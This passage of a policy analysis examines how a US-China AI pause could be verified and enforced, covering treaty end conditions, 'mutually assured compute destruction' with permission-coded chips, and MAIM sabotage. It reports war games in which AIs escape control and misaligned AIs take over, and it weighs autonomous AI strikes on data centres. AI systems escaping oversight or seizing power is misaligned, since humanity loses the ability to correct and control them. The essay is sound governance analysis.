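Ford's doubts about matching nuclear programmes also apply here. A handful of companies own most American compute and have customers to serve, whereas Chinese officials could probably order their companies to redirect compute sooner. Even if both countries could restart in the same time, the United States would bring back much more compute. Negotiators could aim for rough equality and test it with announced drills at a few sites, but the drills would give both sides practice at restarting faster.

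Making a restart slow and conspicuous seems a better goal than making it impossible. Governments could remove some of the networking equipment that large training runs depend on and keep it nearby, in storage sites that both sides had sealed and could watch. The owner could break the seals and retrieve the equipment at any time, but its rival would know within hours. This would not stop AI agents from using the remaining chips for research. The storage sites would also be obvious targets in a war, so governments would need several of them, as well as spare parts.

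The order of the steps matters too. Governments could begin by declaring their chips and admitting inspectors, then put equipment under seal, and destroy chips only if earlier rounds had gone well. Each side would learn a little more about the other's intentions before giving up anything it could not replace. But ten rounds of three months each would take two and a half years, and AI could change radically in that time.

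### Agreeing in advance how the restraint ends

None of the eight treaty regimes Finke surveyed states exactly when its purpose is complete and the whole treaty should end. They mainly cover what happens if a member wants to leave early. For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Those conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. If members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

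A fixed end date lets everyone restart together, so nobody gains by guessing when the others will move. But developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend its last year preparing, and a rival could not easily tell those preparations from a plan to leave early. Members could reduce this confusion by publishing what each may do in the final months.

Conditions based on events are easier to manipulate. If the limits could rise only after a period without AI accidents, a state that wanted to keep the limits in place could arrange an accident. If they could rise only after all the major powers had joined one global AI project, any of those powers could block the increase by staying out. Finke therefore prefers to let the members approve the conditions later, when they know more. This is sensible, but it requires each government to accept limits before it knows what would end them,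 and a government that doubted its rival would probably insist on a short first term.

Finke would leave out the right to withdraw early if every state capable of frontier AI had joined. That would remove one cause of a restart race, since no member could announce a departure in a crisis. But neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to agree, and a government that couldn't leave legally might leave secretly. The treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has signed, has a milder restriction on withdrawal. A member that gives notice and is at war when the 12-month notice period ends stays bound until the war is over.

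An escalator clause would suit AI better. If a state outside the agreement trained a model above the limit, the limit would rise by a set amount for all members, and inspections would continue. The clause should have a property that Reppy and Kelleher (2017) describe in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*. In a lasting system, a disturbance sets off reactions that bring the system back towards balance, whereas a rigid system breaks down when one part moves. The clause would need a ceiling, because members might otherwise follow an outsider step by step to the dangerous level they had agreed to avoid.

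Schelling suggested that in a nuclear crisis, former nuclear powers might agree to rebuild small arsenals together instead of racing, under the same inspections that had monitored their disarmament. The United States and China could include a similar arrangement in an AI agreement before they needed it. If either concluded that the pause had failed, both would resume training up to a fixed level, on declared chips, with each other's inspectors still on site. A government that had already broken the agreement in secret might refuse, but one that had complied would have a response to try before returning to an unrestricted race.

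## Proposals to disable a defector's chips, and whether they would be used

If a state that broke the agreement lost the chips it meant to race with, a compliant state would not have to win a race to restart. Plan A tries to arrange this by putting each country's new chips within its rival's reach. Other proposals would let rivals switch off each other's chips remotely, or would rely on the threat of sabotage without an agreement. All of them can be judged by whether a state that keeps its promises ends up no worse placed than before it signed.

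### How mutually assured compute destruction would work

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, a scheme named after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. It applies to data centres that the United States and China build after their deal begins. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that staff would wreck their own chips before troops could capture them. Both countries would then lose the chips with little bloodshed.

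Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, argues that the sites must be close to the rival. If they were farther away, the two armies might fight over them, one side might keep its chips, or neither might think destroying them was worth the trouble. He also wants the sites far from their owners' cities, because Chinese missiles fired at data centres in northern Virginia, just outside Washington, could start a world war.

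The new chips would also need permission to run. American chips would work only while they kept receiving coded messages from China, and Chinese chips would depend on messages from America. A government that caught its rival cheating could stop sending its messages. But a country whose chips were shut down without provocation could do the same in return, so neither country could expect to disable the other's chips and keep its own running. Kokotajlo recommends using both foreign sites and permission messages. Some people he consulted thought politicians would distrust a technical switch, while others thought politicians would never agree to put their data centres abroad.

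Each country would also keep a reserve of chips beyond its rival's reach. Forethought reports that the reserves would match the compute each country had before the deal. The last column of the table applies Gan's square-root rule to the shares.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world | China's compute compared with America's | America's advantage in research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
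| Chips in use in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 57% | 1.3 times |
| Protected reserves | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10% | 3.2 times |

If only the reserves survived, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. Both countries would lose the growth in computing power since the deal began, so, considering chips alone, an intelligence explosion would be no faster than it would have been in 2030.

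On chips alone, the scheme therefore passes the test for both countries. It does less well on software, which nobody can destroy. A compliant United States would regain its advantage in chips but not its lead in AI, because Plan A makes AI research public and China would know the best American methods by the time of a breakdown. Davidson expects that China would probably have caught up in chip technology too. With ten times China's compute and no better methods, the United States would need about ten months to rebuild the seven-month lead that Epoch AI has measured on average, even if China copied nothing in that time.

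### Whether the response would come in time

A rival can disable a cheat's chips only after it has noticed the cheating, and Davidson fears that noticing could take days. By the earlier estimates, an explosion after a breakdown in 2033 might last two to five weeks, so a three-day delay would use up between a twelfth and a fifth of it. In 2040 the explosion might last between 14 hours and four days, and the same delay would use up most or all of it. Copies of the new models and methods could also outlast the data centres, which would give the cheat a head start in rebuilding.

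Kokotajlo proposes publishing what the research data centres are doing as they do it. If government auditors visited once a month, a company could misbehave between visits or persuade a few inspectors that a dangerous experiment was harmless. With public logs, rival companies and foreign governments would be watching all the time, and many would want to find fault. This should work well when a site stops publishing, because everyone would notice at once, but less well when a site publishes everything and experts disagree about what it means.

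The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises concerns about that second situation. Nuclear deterrence benefits from radar stations that can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other has them. The critique questions how well deterrence would work if the only sign of a launch were a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that one had probably happened. AI monitors would often face similar uncertainty, since safety research and research that makes models more capable can look alike.

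Destroying the chips could also take too long. A cheat might send troops to defend its sites, so Davidson suggests banning both the United States and China from keeping any forces near their data centres or the host countries. Withholding the permission messages would be quicker, but the delay depends on how long each message lasts. If a message let the chips run for a day, they could keep working for up to a day after the rival decided to stop them. Hourly messages would shorten the wait, but a broken cable could then halt a large part of the economy within an hour.

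Host countries are a further complication. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a reader who cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada, especially because Canada is an easy target. Zvi thinks voters would accept this for enough money. Kokotajlo says that other countries could take Canada's place, and that a host could ask for part-ownership of the data centres or the ability to see what they were doing. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that such governments have their own interests and would bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees and access to the technology.

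Host countries would gain real power, because they too could seize or destroy the machines on their soil. Their neighbors would gain some of that power as well. Mongolia borders only China and Russia, so if the United States put its most valuable equipment there, it would be within reach of both. Kokotajlo expects hard negotiations over who may destroy what, and thinks they could plausibly fail.

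### Why a government might prefer to race

Davidson's main concern is that a government able to destroy its rival's chips would choose not to. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its data centres and join the race. It might choose to race because the damage from destroying the data centres would be certain and immediate, while people could disagree about how dangerous racing would be.

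Nuclear deterrence gives little reason to expect that a government would disable a defector's chips. Fear of retaliation keeps the United States and Russia from attacking each other with nuclear weapons, but under Plan A a compliant government has to act despite that fear. If China held back from destroying American data centres because it expected to lose its own, the United States could cheat without punishment.

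The losses from acting would also grow every year. Plan A forecasts that only 8% of Americans will have paid jobs by 2036–37. Everyone would receive a citizen's dividend tied to the amount of compute, and Astral Codex Ten reports that under the plan it would reach $1.6 million a person in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. A president who gave up the country's data centres would cut off most households' income. Davidson adds that the losses would go beyond chips. A defector that kept its chip factories and billions of robots could soon rebuild, so the plan puts these in special zones where the rival can destroy them too. Carrying out the threat would therefore destroy most of the physical economy of both countries.

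An example with invented numbers shows how this weakens the threat. Suppose a government counts its own ruin as a loss of 100 and the loss of its AI economy as 40. If destroying the chips removed all the danger, the government should do it whenever it thought ruin was otherwise more than 40% likely. But if both countries could start racing again from their reserves, destruction might only halve the danger, and the threshold would rise to 80%. If the economy came to depend on AI so much that losing it counted as 60, halving the danger would not justify destroying the chips even if ruin were otherwise certain. Meanwhile, the growing stock of chips would make a breakdown more dangerous.

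The threat would also restrain China more than the United States. Carrying it out after a Chinese breach would increase the American advantage in compute from less than twofold to tenfold, whereas China, if it responded to an American breach, would lose most of its gains relative to the United States. The negotiators could make China more willing to act by setting the reserves at the 2040 shares instead of the old ones, but the United States would then permanently give up its lead in chips.

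Kokotajlo accepts that the economic costs of destroying chips would be huge and says they should be, because otherwise governments would threaten to do it over tariffs. He thinks the scheme should stop only what a major power fears more than economic disaster, with ordinary diplomacy handling the rest. In the interview he imagines a new American president who trusts a company's argument that it can build superintelligence safely. Other governments are uneasy but think things will probably go well, so they are "too chicken to blow up the data centres" and the United States goes ahead.

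Kokotajlo considers even this outcome better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to prepare and governments would have judged the danger to be modest. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that Plan A is worse than doing nothing, but a weaker defence of building so many chips. It also depends on governments judging the risk well, and his greatest fear about the plan is that they will not. He says he would be very happy with a version that banned new data centres and let software improve instead, which is close to what Davidson wants.

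There is little evidence about how leaders would behave. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games, most of which begin a few months before AI systems take over AI research. The American and Chinese players quite often agree to shut down their data centres, but usually after an AI has already escaped control. About ten games began with an informal agreement to follow something like Plan A, and these went better on average. In roughly two of those ten, a new administration lifted the restrictions after a few years and misaligned AIs took over. Real leaders would probably hesitate longer than the players to shut down data centres, because they would be risking a real economy.

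Kokotajlo also points out that in 2026 the Trump administration went from opposing almost all AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of a Claude model. This shows that a government can change its mind quickly, but stopping one company's product does far less harm than wrecking a national economy. Davidson draws the opposite lesson from Nvidia, which successfully lobbied Washington to lift export controls on its chips. The pressure against destroying the data centres would be far greater.

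### Making the threat easier to carry out

Davidson mentions that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres as soon as they detected a breach, without human approval, so that a hesitant government could not hold up the strike. This would make the threat believable, but a single false alarm could ruin both countries. Few governments would accept that risk, particularly in an agreement meant to keep AI from making dangerous decisions.

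Switching chips off would be a better first response than destroying them, provided that they could start again when the messages resumed. If the chips were off for a week, everything that depended on them would lose about 2% of its yearly output. That is a large loss, but a president might accept it on evidence too weak to justify destroying the chips permanently. The two governments could also agree that after a formal alarm, the messages would stop unless both leaders signed an order to continue. If either government could not decide, the chips would then shut down and the intelligence explosion would stop.

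Partial shutdowns would help with lesser disputes, for which Plan A has no set procedure. A government that could withhold permission from a tenth of its rival's chips for a few days would have a response stronger than a complaint but short of catastrophic. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works, American regulators think it too dangerous, and the two presidents threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and argues that governments would want to know the rules for settling disputes before giving a rival so much power over their economies. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better system.

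Aarne and Petrie suggest a narrower power, in which each group of countries could veto only new kinds of training that advance the frontier, or large new deployments of existing models. They warn that this would be harder to build than a simple operating licence for the chips. But it would leave hospitals and factories running, so a government could use it without punishing its own citizens. They do not expect countries to use either power regularly. The purpose of either would be to give a country that was falling behind some leverage to demand that the leader slow down or share its technology.

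Another Plan A author suggests that each country's reserves could hold, besides general-purpose chips, the weights of especially safe models and large numbers of chips that can run only those models. Customers would then keep some service after a breakdown, so carrying out the threat would do less damage. The restricted chips could not train anything new, but they would still speed up a race if the models on them were good at AI research, so the negotiators would have to choose models that were not.

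These changes would also limit the harm from a shutdown unrelated to AI safety. The critic imagines that China, if its economy needed AI chips less than America's did, would disable both countries' chips to gain an advantage. Chinese leaders might worry that an unstable American president would order a shutdown. In either case, a state that had kept every promise could lose much of its economy, and no reserve of chips would restore the jobs its people had given up years before. The full scheme therefore fails the test on economic grounds, but a temporary or partial shutdown comes much closer to passing.

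### When a third power reaches the frontier

If the United States and China destroyed only each other's data centres in 2040, the other countries together would have more than 5,000 times the compute in the American reserve. Neither country would then carry out its threat, so the scheme has to cover every country with a significant number of chips.

Davidson considers a case in which Europe has caught up. Some European data centres would have to be within America's reach and some within China's, so neither country could destroy all of them alone. The United States would have to trust China to do its part. If China sided with Europe, the two could together start an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop.

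Permission messages could avoid this problem if every chip needed a message from every major power. But each additional power might then stop its messages for reasons of its own. If each had a 1% chance a year of causing an unjustified shutdown, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 18% with two powers and nearly 40% with five. Requiring two powers to agree before the chips stopped would make unjustified shutdowns rarer, but it would also let a defector escape punishment with the help of one ally. A scheme with several members therefore has an even greater need than a scheme with two for shutdowns that are short and do little damage.

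### Sabotage without an agreement

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a similar kind of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), would arise without any treaty. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out their reasoning and the objections to it. They reason that a great power would fear for its survival if a rival were about to build superintelligence alone. It would therefore attack the project, first with cyberattacks on data centres and, if necessary, with physical strikes on the chips and their power supply. Each country would expect this and hold back.

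Zvi describes Plan A's scheme as a version of MAIM. The main difference is that Plan A's members prepare for the destruction in advance and agree on what would justify it. Under MAIM, the attacker has to reach targets that the owner is free to defend, usually on its own territory. But the attacker does not automatically lose its own chips, so unless it expects retaliation, it has less reason to hesitate than a member of Plan A would.

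Timing an attack is harder without an agreement, because a government would have no public logs to consult and no agreed definition of a breach. It would have to judge from outside how close a secret project was to superintelligence. Attacking too early might start a war over an ordinary product, and attacking too late would achieve nothing.

An attack might also do too little. The United States has roughly seven to nine times China's compute, so China would have to disable between 86% and 89% of American chips to match it. China could achieve more while disabling fewer chips by hitting the few sites large enough for frontier training, but the weights and the researchers would survive. Similarly, the 2025 strikes on Iran destroyed thousands of centrifuges but left the enriched uranium unaccounted for. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China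 both have them, and either would find it hard to tell a limited strike on a data centre from the start of a larger attack.

Supporters of MAIM propose to reduce these dangers by making clear in advance how each side would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see what happens inside them. Each step would help, but together they amount to much of an arms-control agreement. If governments could agree on all that, they could probably also agree on permission messages, which would be safer to use than missiles.

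MAIM would give a state that pauses alone another way to stop a rival besides restarting its own programme. But the state cannot know whether an attack will work until it tries. If the attack fails, the state faces an angry rival that is still ahead, and perhaps a war. MAIM therefore fails the test more clearly than Plan A's scheme does, although a government could attempt it today.

### Sharing the gains from a secret advance

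A country that cheated would also gain less if other countries could use whatever it built. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which a country that trains a leading model must give others access to it, perhaps at a market price. The others could run the model privately on their own chips but could not copy its weights or remove its safeguards, and the owner could not revoke their access. The chips might be designed not to run a new model until its owner had shared it, though this would probably require a trusted third party to hold the model in the meantime.

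Enforcing such a rule would not require destroying anything, so a government would not need unusual courage to do it. A follower that kept its promises would be better off than before because it would have the leader's models. The leader would lose most of the advantage of being ahead and get little in return, unless it feared a race more than it valued its lead. The rule would also not protect against a model that was dangerous to everyone, since sharing the model would only give more parties access to it.

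Leading countries would rather make a smaller promise, which Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee. The leader would keep its advantage but agree not to build anything that threatened other countries' security, such as missile defences good enough to defeat their nuclear deterrents. Inspectors could check for known technologies of that kind, but they might not recognise one that AI systems had just invented. By then, a country that had accepted the promise could be too far behind to demand better terms. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect countries that are behind to press for a say over the leader's AI, or a share in it, while they still have the military and economic strength to bargain.
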